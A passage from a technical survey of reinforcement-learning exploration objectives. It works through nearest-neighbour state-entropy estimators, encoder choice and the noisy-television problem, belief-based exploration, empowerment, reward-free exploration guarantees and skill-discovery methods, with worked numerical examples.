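|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | All states from the current policy's latest episodes | 4 in most environments, 50 in one |
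| APT | A random batch from the replay buffer | The best of 3, 5 and 10, averaged |
| RE3 | A random batch from the replay buffer | 5 in the mazes of Kim and colleagues |
| k-means | The other cluster centres | 1 |
| Value-conditional | A batch of latest states or from the replay buffer | 5 in mazes, 12 for robots |

The set of states the agent searches determines which entropy it estimates. States from the current policy's latest episodes give an estimate of the state entropy defined earlier, but the agent needs fresh data after every large policy change. A replay buffer contains states visited by many past policies, so the agent gets a high reward for going where none of them went. As with MaxEnt's mixture, the buffer can cover far more states than the current policy. Searching only the current episode gives an estimate of the single-episode entropy, and maximizing that usually requires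 a policy with memory.

Using a random batch instead of the whole buffer saves computation and seems to do little harm. Kim and colleagues increased the batch for their bonus from 256 or 512 states to 1,024 and found stable results on two robot tasks.

A larger k makes the density estimate less noisy but also less detailed. If the density is constant inside the ball, the standard error of the estimated log density at a single state is about 1.28 nats at k = 1, 0.53 at k = 4, 0.29 at k = 12 and 0.14 at k = 50. But a larger k needs a larger ball, and the density may vary within it. The table shows the effect on the line after the agent has also visited 10.5.

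| Position | k = 1 | k = 2 | Average of two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 1.66 |
| 10.5 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.70 |

With k = 1, two visits are enough to make the far end of the line less rewarding than the well-explored end. With k = 2, it takes three. In the deep-learning experiments, the exact value of k seems to matter less, and Mutti and colleagues found little or no sensitivity to it.

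### What distances mean in many dimensions

The estimator assumes that the density hardly changes inside each ball, which in many dimensions requires far more samples than an agent can collect. If 10,000 states are spread evenly over a unit cube, the nearest neighbour is about 0.006 away in two dimensions but at least about 0.88 away in 24, where two random points are typically about 2 apart. In 24 dimensions, each ball therefore covers much of the cube's width and extends beyond its sides. The formula includes this outside volume, which the agent can never reach, and so overestimates the entropy. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 17 million times as many in 24.

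On the Humanoid, MEPOL estimates entropy over 24 dimensions from 10,000 states per batch. The estimate rose steadily during training, as it did in an artificial 200-dimensional grid, and the Humanoid learned to crawl and stand up. The estimate can therefore guide learning even when its absolute value means little. But a rise in the estimate is weak evidence that the agent covers more of its environment. Counting visits on a grid over a few meaningful dimensions, as in the MEPOL experiments, is a better check.

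In practice, researchers estimate entropy over fewer dimensions. Mutti and colleagues left out velocities, partly because they are unstable and prone to spikes, and used only the robot's spatial coordinates when preparing it for navigation and standing up. Liu and Abbeel reduced the encoder's output from 50 numbers to 15.

### The estimator in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly keep the estimator and change how agents use it. *K-Myriad* (2026), which trains many agents in parallel without a task, still describes the estimator as a common approach. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds the bonus, with a fixed encoder, to imitation learning to help an agent that has only a few expert examples.

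Other work addresses the conflict between seeking novelty and completing the task. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents over-explore when an episode continues after they complete the task, and that discounting the entropy reward more heavily than the task reward helps. A bonus of 1 per step forever has a discounted sum of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but 10 at 0.9.

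*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses a difficulty that arises with teams of agents. If two agents each spread their time evenly over ten positions, the team's effective number of joint states is 100 when they move independently but only 10 when they always stand together. Each agent's own entropy is the same in both cases, so rewarding it separately does not encourage the agents to split up. Working out each agent's contribution to the joint entropy is much harder.

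Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, use RE3's estimate to measure novelty. For each state, they give every action a probability proportional to the exponential of the novelty it leads to. Deep inside the explored region, all actions lead to similar novelty, so the probabilities are nearly even. At the edge, one action leads to more novelty than the others, so the probabilities have low entropy. The agent's reward is the negative of this entropy rather than the novelty itself, which draws the agent to the edge. If one action leads to novelty 0.69 and another to 2.20, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82 and the reward is −0.47, compared with −0.69 when both lead to equal novelty.

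On a walking robot with sparse rewards, their agent reached an average return of 706, while RE3 and three other methods failed to learn effectively. They built all the methods on soft actor-critic and used five seeds. The sparse-reward tasks, which follow earlier work, reward the agent only for getting far from its starting point, so a method that seeks the edge of the known region has an advantage. Their method needs a learned model of the environment to predict where untried actions lead, which adds computation and, as they acknowledge, may make training unstable.

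*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the shifting reward. Its agent learns to reach any goal state it is given, a task whose reward stays the same throughout training, and novelty affects only which goal it picks. *SUN* still estimates novelty from neighbours, but it fixes the radius of a ball around each state and counts the states inside, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimator fixes the count and measures the radius. A state's novelty is one divided by its count. With a radius of 1, the positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 have counts of 2, 3, 2 and 1 (each count includes the position itself), so their novelties are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

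The agent multiplies each state's novelty by an estimate of how soon it can reach that state. From position 2, moving one unit per step with a discount factor of 0.99, it gives position 10 a score of 0.92 and position 0 a score of 0.49. A state it cannot reach scores zero, however novel it is. An entropy bonus has no such term, so the agent has to learn from experience which novel states are out of reach. Yang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed two others that also balance novelty and reachability, both on standard tasks and on new ones with unreachable states and one-way passages.

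## Choosing which differences between states count

The estimators in the previous section compute entropy from distances between states, so the result depends on which features the distance includes and how much weight each one gets. Designers set both when they choose the units, the list of states or the encoder, and their choice can change which policy is best.

### Stretching a coordinate

Suppose an encoder replaces each state x with y = g(x), where g is smooth and reversible. If f is the density of the agent's visits, then

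H(y) = H(x) + ∫ f(x) ln|det J(x)| dx.

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which g scales volumes near x. The last term is the logarithm of this factor, averaged over the states the agent visits.

If g enlarges every region equally, as the switch from metres to centimetres did in the previous section, the last term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation* (2026) gives the two-dimensional case, where rescaling the coordinates by a and b adds ln|ab| to the entropy and can make it negative.

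Uneven stretching changes the ranking. Suppose an encoder stretches only the last metre of a ten-metre corridor, by a factor of ten. The encoded corridor is 19 units long, and an agent that spreads its time evenly over it spends 10/19 of its time, or 53%, in the last metre. In general, the density that maximizes the encoded entropy is proportional to |det J(x)|, if the agent can produce it, so the agent spends the most time where the encoder magnifies differences most. *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that the Jacobian term can also be large and negative, in which case the encoder cancels out variety in its input.

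One remedy is to measure entropy relative to a reference density m, as −∫ f(x) ln(f(x)/m(x)) dx. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) notes that this version does not change under reversible transformations, because f and m change by the same factor. But it is highest when f equals m, so designers still have to decide what counts as an even spread when they choose m.

### Merging and splitting states

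Discrete entropy does not have this problem with units. It stays the same if we relabel the states one-to-one, as *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) explains, but it changes if we merge or split them.

Counting the three top-row cells of the eight-cell ring as a single state lowers the maximum entropy from ln 8 to ln 6. An agent that visits all eight cells evenly now spends three-eighths of its time in the merged state, so its effective number of states is 5.3 instead of 6. To reach 6, it has to cut its time in the top row to one-sixth, and it could spend all of that time in one of the three cells without losing entropy.

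Splitting has the opposite effect. Suppose one cell of the ring has a television, visible only from there, that shows one of 100 pictures at random at every step. If the state includes the picture, there are 107 states, and the maximum entropy rises to ln 107. When every step counts equally (γ = 1), an agent can reach this maximum by circling the ring and staying in front of the television with probability 0.99 at each step. It then spends 93% of its time there, so its effective number of cells is only 1.4, even though its effective number of states is 107.

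### The noisy television

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits the noisy-television problem to Burda and colleagues (2018) and describes it as a confusion between two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty from lack of data shrinks as the agent learns, while noise stays unpredictable however much data it collects. A reward for prediction error treats both alike, so the agent can keep earning it by watching random pictures.

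State entropy fails for a different reason. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which compares models of exploration, notes that entropy methods reward novelty whether or not a model could predict it. If the television showed the same 100 pictures in a fixed loop, a reward for prediction error would fade once the agent had learned the loop. An entropy-maximizing agent would still spend 93% of its time watching it, because each picture would still be a different state.

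Noise does not always help an agent learn about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example in which an agent chooses once between reading a sensor that shows whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of random digits and colours switched on. Two standard rewards for unpredictable observations always favour the display.

When entropy is computed exactly, noise changes the best policy only if the agent can seek it out or avoid it. A television visible from every cell would not change the best policy because, like the lamp in the first section, it would raise every policy's score equally. Nearest-neighbour rewards can go wrong even then, because noise adds to the distances between states. For example, a state that differs from its nearest neighbour only in a lamp's random brightness can receive as much reward as one that differs only in position.

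| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in position | 3 | 0 |
| Change in flicker | 0.1 | 5 |
| Raw distance R | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Reward ln(1 + R) | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Reward if position counts double | 1.95 | 1.79 |
| Reward if the encoder drops flicker | 1.39 | 0 |

With raw distances, the agent gets more reward for the state in which it has not moved. Weighting position by more than about 1.67 reverses the order, so switching from metres to feet would be enough. With unlimited samples, the units would not affect the ranking of policies, as the formula above shows, but in the small batches that deep agents use, the feature with the largest spread dominates the distance.

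### What different encoders keep

Designers can easily drop the flicker if they know which number records it. In the *URLB* benchmark, the default encoder for agents that receive numerical states, such as joint angles, leaves them unchanged, so the simulator's units determine how much each feature counts. An agent that learns from images needs an encoder that separates useful differences from noise. The table lists the main approaches. RE3, APT and Proto-RL combine their encoders with an entropy reward. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) and C-TeC use prediction-based rewards, but their encoders could also be used to estimate entropy.

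| Encoder | Training signal | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random network (RE3) | None, the weights stay fixed | Cheap, and old vectors never change |
| Inverse dynamics (ICM) | Predict which action led from one state to the next | Can ignore whatever the agent's actions do not affect |
| Image contrast (APT) | Match two altered copies of the same image and separate different images | Needs only images, with no record of actions |
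| Prototypes (Proto-RL) | Group encoded states into clusters | Summarizes the replay buffer in a small set of cluster centres |
| Time contrast (C-TeC) | Pick out a state's real future from among other states' futures | Can ignore noise that carries no information about the future |

A random network is not trained to separate movement from flicker, so large random changes in the input usually produce large changes in its output vector. This may partly explain why APT did worse on Atari with a fixed random encoder than with a trained one, though that experiment did not test for noise.

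ICM trains one network to predict the action and another to predict the next encoded state, and the second network's error is the reward. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains that only the action-prediction loss trains the encoder, which lets it discard variation unrelated to the agent's actions. This no longer protects the agent from a noisy television if the agent holds the remote control. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes this case from a television that is already on. When a button press changes the picture, the change reveals the action, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about the picture, and the next picture is still unpredictable. ICM's encoder can also discard too much. If a robot's joints are enough to identify every action, the encoder need not record where a box is.

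APT's encoder keeps whatever still distinguishes one image from another after the alterations, and a random picture on a television distinguishes images very well. Designers can make the encoder ignore a difference by including it in the alterations. For robots with numerical states, one implementation of APT adds random noise to every number in the state, which trains the encoder to ignore small changes in all the numbers, whether they come from flicker or movement.

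Proto-RL, from 2021, clusters the replay buffer with a contrastive method called SwAV and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. *URLB* describes the reward as the sum of the log distances from a state to its nearest prototypes. APT instead compares each state with a random batch. The prototypes still depend on the encoder's learned features, so a television with many distinct pictures could take up several clusters. A limited number of prototypes also represents the rest of the environment more coarsely.

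Features based on time can fail when the only training signal is to predict the next encoded state, because the encoder can make the task easy by giving many states similar vectors. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) shows this with 10,000 evenly spaced positions in a simple movement task. An encoder trained only on prediction lost the layout of the environment, and adding a term that pushed the vectors to be orthogonal recovered much of it.

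Contrastive training avoids this collapse by comparing states, but what the encoder learns depends on which states are compared. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) trained an encoder on a swinging pendulum with noise that stayed the same throughout each trajectory. When the comparison states came from other trajectories, the encoder grouped states by trajectory instead of smoothly recording the pendulum's angle, because the noise was enough to match each state to its future.

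### C-TeC: a reward for unpredictable futures

C-TeC, which Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, propose, uses time-based features for the reward as well as the encoder. One network encodes a state and action as φ(s, a), and another encodes a future state as ψ(s_f). To choose the future state, the algorithm takes a recorded trajectory and skips ahead by a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution. The similarity score C is the negative distance between the two vectors. The loss for one example is

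−ln [exp(C((s, a), s_f)/τ) / Σ exp(C((s, a), s_j)/τ)], summing over the real future and the futures of other states in the batch.

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in distance affect the probabilities. Suppose τ = 1, the real future is at distance 1, and two other futures are at distance 3. The networks then assign probability 0.79 to the real future, and the loss is 0.24. Training brings the real future closer and pushes the others away.

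The agent's intrinsic reward is the distance ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖ to a sampled future state, so it is high when the networks cannot predict what will follow. Mohamed and colleagues leave the sum in the loss out of the reward, arguing that it roughly measures how common the current state is and that including it would push the agent towards lower state entropy.

With perfect networks, the similarity score equals ln p(s_f|s, a) − ln p(s_f), where p is the distribution of futures in the replay buffer. The expected reward is then

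−KL(p(s_f|s, a) ‖ p(s_f)) = H(S_f|s, a) + E[ln p(s_f)].

The first term is high when many different futures could follow, and the second is high when those futures are already common in the buffer. The formula resembles the reward of Bolland and colleagues, which compares an agent's future states with a target distribution, but C-TeC's target is the agent's own past experience, which keeps changing.

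Plain state entropy, by contrast, rewards a state with −ln p(s). Suppose 80% of the states in the buffer are in a left-hand room and 20% in a right-hand room, and an agent that enters a room stays there. State entropy gives a reward of 0.22 in the left room and 1.61 in the right, while ideal C-TeC gives −0.22 and −1.61. The higher reward is therefore in the rarer room under state entropy and in the more familiar one under ideal C-TeC. Ideal C-TeC gives its maximum reward, zero, at a doorway from which the agent goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time.

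Two toy environments in the paper show the same preferences, and the C-TeC agent did not spread its visits evenly in either. One is a small tree where moves from the root usually succeed but moves down from the next level usually fail. The agent stayed at a node on that level, from which it could reach several different states. In the other environment, it chose the branch whose end state was already the most common in the buffer.

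The ideal formula cannot fully explain why C-TeC explores. In practice, the networks also predict badly in unfamiliar places, which raises the reward there. Mohamed and colleagues tested a single network that takes the state, action and future together. It explored poorly, although in principle it could learn the same similarity score, and they conclude that effective exploration requires two separate encoders. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence also made exploration much worse, so the form of the objective matters too. The experiments do not measure how much of the exploration comes from prediction errors and how much from the ideal objective.

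In theory, APT's reward fades to zero as the agent covers the environment, but C-TeC's reward does not. Mohamed and colleagues see this as an advantage. In a simplified analysis, they also found no stable distribution of visits that training would easily settle into. The analysis assumes perfect networks and deterministic one-step futures, which they call "very unrealistic". If the result holds in practice, the pretrained policy may depend on when designers stop training.

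### C-TeC's noise and maze tests

Contrastive training should discard a picture that changes at random at every step, because it does not help the networks match a state to its future. Mohamed and colleagues tested this on a 256 by 256 grid with a region of random colours. The agent covered the whole grid, and they found no sign that the noise made exploration worse. They compared the agent only with the maximum possible coverage, so the test does not show whether other methods would have failed. The test also does not cover noise that stays constant for a whole episode, such as a television tuned to one channel, which could help the networks match states to futures, as in the pendulum experiment.

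The maze tests used a four-legged Ant and a Humanoid, and a third test used a robot arm that moves a cube between bins. The researchers divided positions into small cells and counted how many the agent reached. The table gives averages, including for a model-based exploration method from 2015.

| Environment | Positions counted | C-TeC, 30 million steps | C-TeC, 500 million steps | Model-based method |
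|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | Torso | 1,119 | 2,500 | 849 |
| Humanoid maze | Torso | 102 | 230 | 31 |
| Robot arm | Cube | 31,150 | 135,000 | 35,000 |

C-TeC also reached more positions than ICM, APT, random actions and random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states where it cannot predict the output of a fixed random network. Each agent ran with five random seeds. Of these methods, only C-TeC trained the Humanoid to escape its maze by jumping over the wall.

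The results were closer against ETD, a 2025 method that rewards an agent for being many steps away from every earlier state in the episode. C-TeC and ETD performed similarly in the Ant maze. C-TeC did better with the Humanoid, though its results varied more between runs, and ETD did better with the robot arm. Taking some comparison states from the same episode improved C-TeC's coverage with the Humanoid and the arm, which fits the pendulum result.

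The score counts each position once, no matter how briefly the agent visited it. It resembles Rényi entropy of order 0, so a high score does not mean the agent spread its time evenly or that its final policy covers the maze.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The encoder determines which parts of the state to keep, but sometimes the agent's sensors don't capture all of the state in the first place. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case by giving the agent only an observation that depends on the environment's true state, possibly with noise.

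An agent may then collect varied observations without visiting varied states. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot searching unknown ground for an injured person. The robot can get varied observations by turning its camera in every direction, but it has to move to find the person.

Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove a lower limit on the entropy of the true states S from that of the observations X:

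H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S).

The term H(X|S) is the average noise in the observations. The inequality holds because the entropy of the observation cannot exceed the joint entropy of the state and observation, which is H(S) + H(X|S). High observation entropy therefore guarantees high state entropy when there is little noise. In the ring with the television, the cell is the true state and the observation includes the picture. The effective number of observations is 107, and noise accounts for a factor of 74, so the effective number of cells is 107/74, or about 1.4.

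State entropy can be low or high when observation entropy is low. If all eight cells of the ring look the same, the observation entropy is zero whatever the agent does. Zamboni and colleagues give an upper limit on how far state entropy can exceed observation entropy, but it does not hold in general. The limit is the logarithm of the largest singular value of the observation matrix, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. For eight identical-looking cells, the limit is ln √8, or 1.04 nats, but the gap is 2.08 nats for an agent that visits them evenly. The printed proof assumes that the agent is almost always in one state.

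The gridworld tests, with 16 runs each, are consistent with the lower limit. Agents that maximized observation entropy did nearly as well as agents that could see the true state when observations had little noise, but much worse when observations were noisier. In a third grid, one area had almost random observations and another had reliable ones. A penalty on unreliable observations moved the agent towards the reliable area and raised its true state entropy. The penalty requires knowing how the sensors behave, and its theoretical guarantee depends on the faulty upper limit, so the evidence for it is experimental.

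A better-informed agent can maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state and is updated after every action and observation. Zamboni and colleagues' second method draws a state from each belief and maximizes the entropy of these believed states. But the agent can increase its score by staying uncertain. In the ring of identical-looking cells, an agent that starts with no idea where it is and never moves would keep assigning equal probability to all eight cells, so its believed states would look like perfect coverage. Zamboni and colleagues call this the hallucination problem and add a penalty for uncertain beliefs.

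The tests used small grids, including one with four rooms where the agent could observe only which room it was in. Observation entropy in that grid is highest when the agent spends equal time in each room, even if it uses only a few cells in each. Beliefs worked much better than observations when the sensors were poor, and the penalty sped up learning or improved the final result. It also made agents more robust to errors in the belief. Most of these tests used exact beliefs, which require a correct model of the environment.

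### Paying for the chosen features

Designers must still choose which differences between states count even when an agent has beliefs about the state, because a belief is defined over a list of possible states. The agent will try to vary its position if its beliefs are about its position, or the television's picture if they are about the picture.

The Humanoid's full observation has 268 numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities, so an agent could earn a high entropy reward based on raw distances by changing its posture without going anywhere. In a variant of their robot experiments, Mohamed and colleagues explicitly chose which differences count by replacing the full future state in C-TeC's reward with the torso's position in the mazes and the cube's position for the robot arm. The arm was then rewarded for making the cube's future position hard to predict, so its own posture mattered only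 through its effect on the cube. C-TeC reached more positions than the other methods in this variant too.

It is often sensible for designers to choose the features, since this directs exploration towards what later tasks are likely to need. But it means that "reward-free" agents still depend on the designers' judgement about what matters. For example, if the features are the items an agent carries, the agent is rewarded for changing what it carries, whether or not the items are useful.

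## Testing whether broad coverage brings control

An agent controls its surroundings if it can reliably bring about a state that someone has chosen. For that, many states must be possible outcomes and the agent's choice must determine which of them occurs. State entropy measures only how varied the outcomes are. To separate the two requirements, let Z be something the agent chooses, such as a button or a learned skill, and let S be the state that follows. The mutual information between them is

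I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

Coverage objectives raise H(S), the variety of the outcomes S, but leave out H(S | Z), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the choice Z. Empowerment is the largest value of H(S) − H(S | Z).

### A lever and a panel

Suppose a lever sends an agent to one of eight rooms at random. A second agent has a panel of eight buttons, each leading to a different room, and presses them equally often. The table adds two faulty panels, where a button that fails sends the agent to one of the other seven rooms at random.

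| Device | State entropy (bits) | Uncertainty left once we know the choice (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of reaching a chosen room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Panel that works half the time | 3 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Panel that works 90% of the time | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 90% |
| Panel that always works | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The effective number of rooms is eight in every row, so a coverage score cannot tell the lever from the perfect panel.

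Mutual information can never exceed H(S), so an agent needs varied outcomes to control many states. Reducing H(S | Z) alone does not help, since an agent that never leaves its starting room has perfectly predictable outcomes but no empowerment. Agents that minimize surprise, the subject of the next section, can end up close to this.

In a deterministic world, an agent's coverage comes entirely from its own choices. If Z lists every action and when the agent stops, H(S | Z) is zero and the mutual information equals the state entropy. But such a policy can still be no better than chance at reaching a chosen room. An agent that presses the buttons of the perfect panel at random covers all eight rooms, but when asked for room 5, it gets there only one time in eight.

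### Objectives that skip the informative action

State entropy can also make an agent prefer the lever. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett describe a world with a starting state and two end states, left and right, which the agent can't leave. One action, TEST, always leads to the same end state, but the agent doesn't know in advance which one. The other, RANDOM, is equally likely to lead to either.

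If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, it spends a share 1 − γ of its time in the starting state, γ(1 + p)/2 in the end state that TEST leads to, and γ(1 − p)/2 in the other. The state entropy is

H(d) = h(γ) + γ · h((1 + p)/2),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The second term is largest for a fair coin, so p = 0 is best at every discount factor. The table uses γ = 0.9.

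| Probability of TEST | Effective number of states | Error in predicting what TEST does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0% |

Every entropy maximizer therefore chooses RANDOM, and can then only guess where TEST leads.

This result depends on how we set up the objective. Viteri and colleagues compute the entropy separately for each possible world and choose the policy whose lowest entropy across those worlds is highest. If we instead averaged the visits over the two worlds first, with equal probability, every value of p would score the same. The example also counts states rather than state-action pairs. With pairs, an agent at γ = 0.9 would get credit for trying both actions and would choose TEST in about 17% of its runs, which is enough over many runs to learn what TEST does.

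Empowerment fails in the alarm world from the previous section, where an alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action selects one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, a sensor immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display goes dead. In play mode, the agent never gets that report, but the display stays on and the agent can change its digits by pressing buttons. In both modes, the agent hears the alarm if it rings.

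A live display gives the agent one bit of empowerment every second step, because the agent's button press sets one digit. The alarm and a dead display give none. If the agent inspects with probability s, its long-run average empowerment is (1 − s)/2 bits per step, which is highest when it never inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove that never inspecting also maximizes empowerment for every discount factor and for planned action sequences of any fixed length. Waiting cannot replace inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it could still ring later.

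The empowered agent does gain control in this world, but only over a display whose workings it already knows. The paper's criterion instead measures the evidence an agent collects. An agent does well if someone with only the history recorded under its policy could produce histories that look like those of any other policy. The same procedure must work in every possible world, without using information about which one is real. The error is the largest difference in probability, in the worst world, between the imitated histories and the real ones. An agent that inspects can imitate the display because it knows the display's random rule, but an agent that skips inspection cannot imitate the sensor's report and has an error of 1/2.

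| Objective | World | Chance that a maximizer takes the informative action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State entropy | Three states | 0 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm | 0 | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | Five states | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| DIAYN (a skill-learning method) | Another five states | Between 0 and 1/2 | Between 1/4 and 1/2 |

These errors can't be used to rank the objectives, because they come from different worlds. They prove that each objective can fail, but Viteri and colleagues designed the worlds for this purpose, so the examples are weak evidence of how often failures occur in ordinary environments. When the set of possible worlds is finite, some other rewards avoid the problem. For example, a reward for the expected reduction in uncertainty about which world is real rises whenever a policy collects strictly better evidence.

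The criterion has limits of its own:

- It concerns policies that maximize an objective exactly. An agent that is still learning may try TEST many times before it settles on RANDOM.
- It measures evidence and not control. Inspection satisfies it perfectly although it permanently disables the display.
- It gives the agent unlimited time to collect evidence and sets no common deadline.
- Sometimes no policy can meet it. If an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, it must do without the other.
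- No algorithm can compute a score that respects the criterion for every possible policy, because that would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

Viteri and colleagues also planned three-step policies for 22 small sets of possible worlds. Planning with a version of their score led to smaller errors than planning with a standard reward for changes in belief in 18 sets, equal errors in two and larger errors in two. They designed this analysis after inspecting the cases, and their score won none of the comparisons in an earlier benchmark.

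### What covering data guarantees

The argument for broad coverage is that an agent can later use its data to optimize rewards it did not know while exploring. Jin and colleagues prove that, with enough well-spread data, an agent can compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward, even one an adversary chooses after exploration ends. It can do this for any number of rewards without collecting more data.

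The method creates an ordinary reinforcement-learning task for every combination of a state and a step in the episode. The agent gets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It learns policies for getting there, and once there it chooses its action at random. After training on all the tasks, it runs policies picked at random from the whole collection and uses the recorded results to estimate the transition probabilities. With these estimates it can plan for any reward it is later given.

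This works because a plan can go wrong only where the estimated transitions are wrong. Jin and colleagues ensure that no policy reaches any state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as it appears in the recorded data, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. The agent therefore has data about every state-action pair that a later plan might use.

For this guarantee, Jin and colleagues set the threshold δ, below which they ignore hard-to-reach states, to ε/(2SH²), where ε is the target error. There are SH combinations of state and step, and a mistake in one of them loses at most H in reward, so ignoring these states reduces the reward by at most SH · δ · H = ε/2. For 5 states, 10 steps and a target error of 0.1, δ is 0.0001.

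Learning one known task takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, while any reward-free method, which explores without knowing the reward in advance, needs at least S times as many. The upper bound for the method of Jin and colleagues is much higher, on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε. With 2 actions in the same example, this bound is about 125 billion episodes before logarithmic factors, nearly all from the second term.

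Later work reduced the number of samples needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) uses a simpler algorithm that directly reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an algorithm that removes another factor of H. For environments with too many states to list, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a method whose sample bound depends on the number of features that describe each state and action, not on the number of states.

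An entropy maximizer can also supply the covering data. But Jin and colleagues calculate that finding one accurately enough with the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues takes a number of episodes that grows with S⁵, while the main term of Jin and colleagues' own bound grows with S².

Several assumptions limit how far this applies to deep agents. In the basic setting, the agent observes its state exactly, there are few enough states to visit each one many times, the dynamics never change, and every episode starts from the same distribution. The later reward must also be a function of the states the agent recorded. For example, if the designers left a key's location out of the state, no amount of coverage will let the agent plan to fetch the key.

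Restarts matter most for the three-state world. An agent that restarts many times and tries both actions learns where TEST leads and can then plan accordingly. The guarantee also applies to the data and the planner together. The exploring policy may be unable to reach a particular state on request. A deep agent without an accurate model of its world may be unable to use its data to learn a policy that can do so.

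### Learning skills instead of a single policy

Skill learning builds the choice Z into the agent. The policy receives a label z, usually drawn at random at the start of an episode, and training makes the resulting states depend on the label. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, maximize the mutual information between the label and the final state. Estimating H(S) is hard, so they start from the equivalent form

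I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

A second network, q, tries to guess the label from the starting and final states, and the agent gets the reward

r = ln q(z | s₀, s) − ln p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label. The agent earns more when its final state gives the label away, which happens only if other labels lead elsewhere.

With eight skills and the panel that works 90% of the time, if q guesses as well as possible, the agent earns log₂(8 × 0.9), or 2.85 bits, when it reaches the right room. When the button fails, q gives the true label a probability of only 1/70, and the reward is −3.13 bits. The average is 2.25 bits, which is the panel's empowerment. A less accurate q lowers the average, so the average reward never exceeds the information.

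In a gridworld where random pushes moved the agent at 20% of its steps, 30 learned skills ended in different small areas. Another grid shows why skills need to respond to what happens. Its cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard between those where only left and right are safe and those where only up and down are safe. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a fixed sequence of actions soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on, makes an unsafe move and gets stuck in a corner for a long time. Empowerment measured with fixed sequences is low in the open area and falls as the sequences get longer. The learned skills, which observed the agent's position at every step, crossed the area safely.

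Gregor and colleagues also propose a version without labels, in which the agent's whole path serves as the choice. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this version's reward is biased in environments with random transitions, which can seriously reduce the empowerment the agent achieves.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called DIAYN. It rewards the agent when the label of its current skill can be recognized from the states it visits, and it keeps the actions within each skill as random as possible. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump without any task reward. In several benchmark environments, one of the learned skills solved the benchmark's intended task.

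### Why skills stay close to home

Skills can be distinguishable and still cover little of the environment. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a maze whose rooms connect through narrow openings. With standard skill-discovery methods, most skills visited different parts of the first room, which an untrained random policy could already reach.

Their explanation is that the reward favors familiar states over new ones. Suppose there are N skills, each equally likely. In a state that only one skill visits, q gives that skill's label probability 1, so the reward is ln 1 − ln(1/N) = ln N, the maximum. In a state that the agent has never visited, q has no data and gives every label probability 1/N, so the reward is ln(1/N) − ln(1/N) = 0. With eight skills, the agent gets 2.08 nats for each visit to the familiar state and nothing for reaching the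 new one. Campos and colleagues prove that methods based on H(S) − H(S | Z) have the same problem when they estimate H(S) from the agent's own visits.

A fixed number of skills also limits the value of the objective, because I(S; Z) cannot exceed H(Z), which is ln 8 for eight equally likely labels. Eight skills that stop in eight neighbouring cells already reach this limit, even if the maze has thousands of cells.

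Campos and colleagues propose three separate stages. First, the designers obtain a range of states for the skills to cover, either from an exploration method such as state-entropy maximization or from an outside source of valid states. Second, a neural network divides these states among the labels. Third, the agent learns to reach the states that belong to each label, with a reward that no longer changes as it learns. These skills covered much more of the maze. The first stage remains difficult, and the method leaves it to another exploration algorithm.

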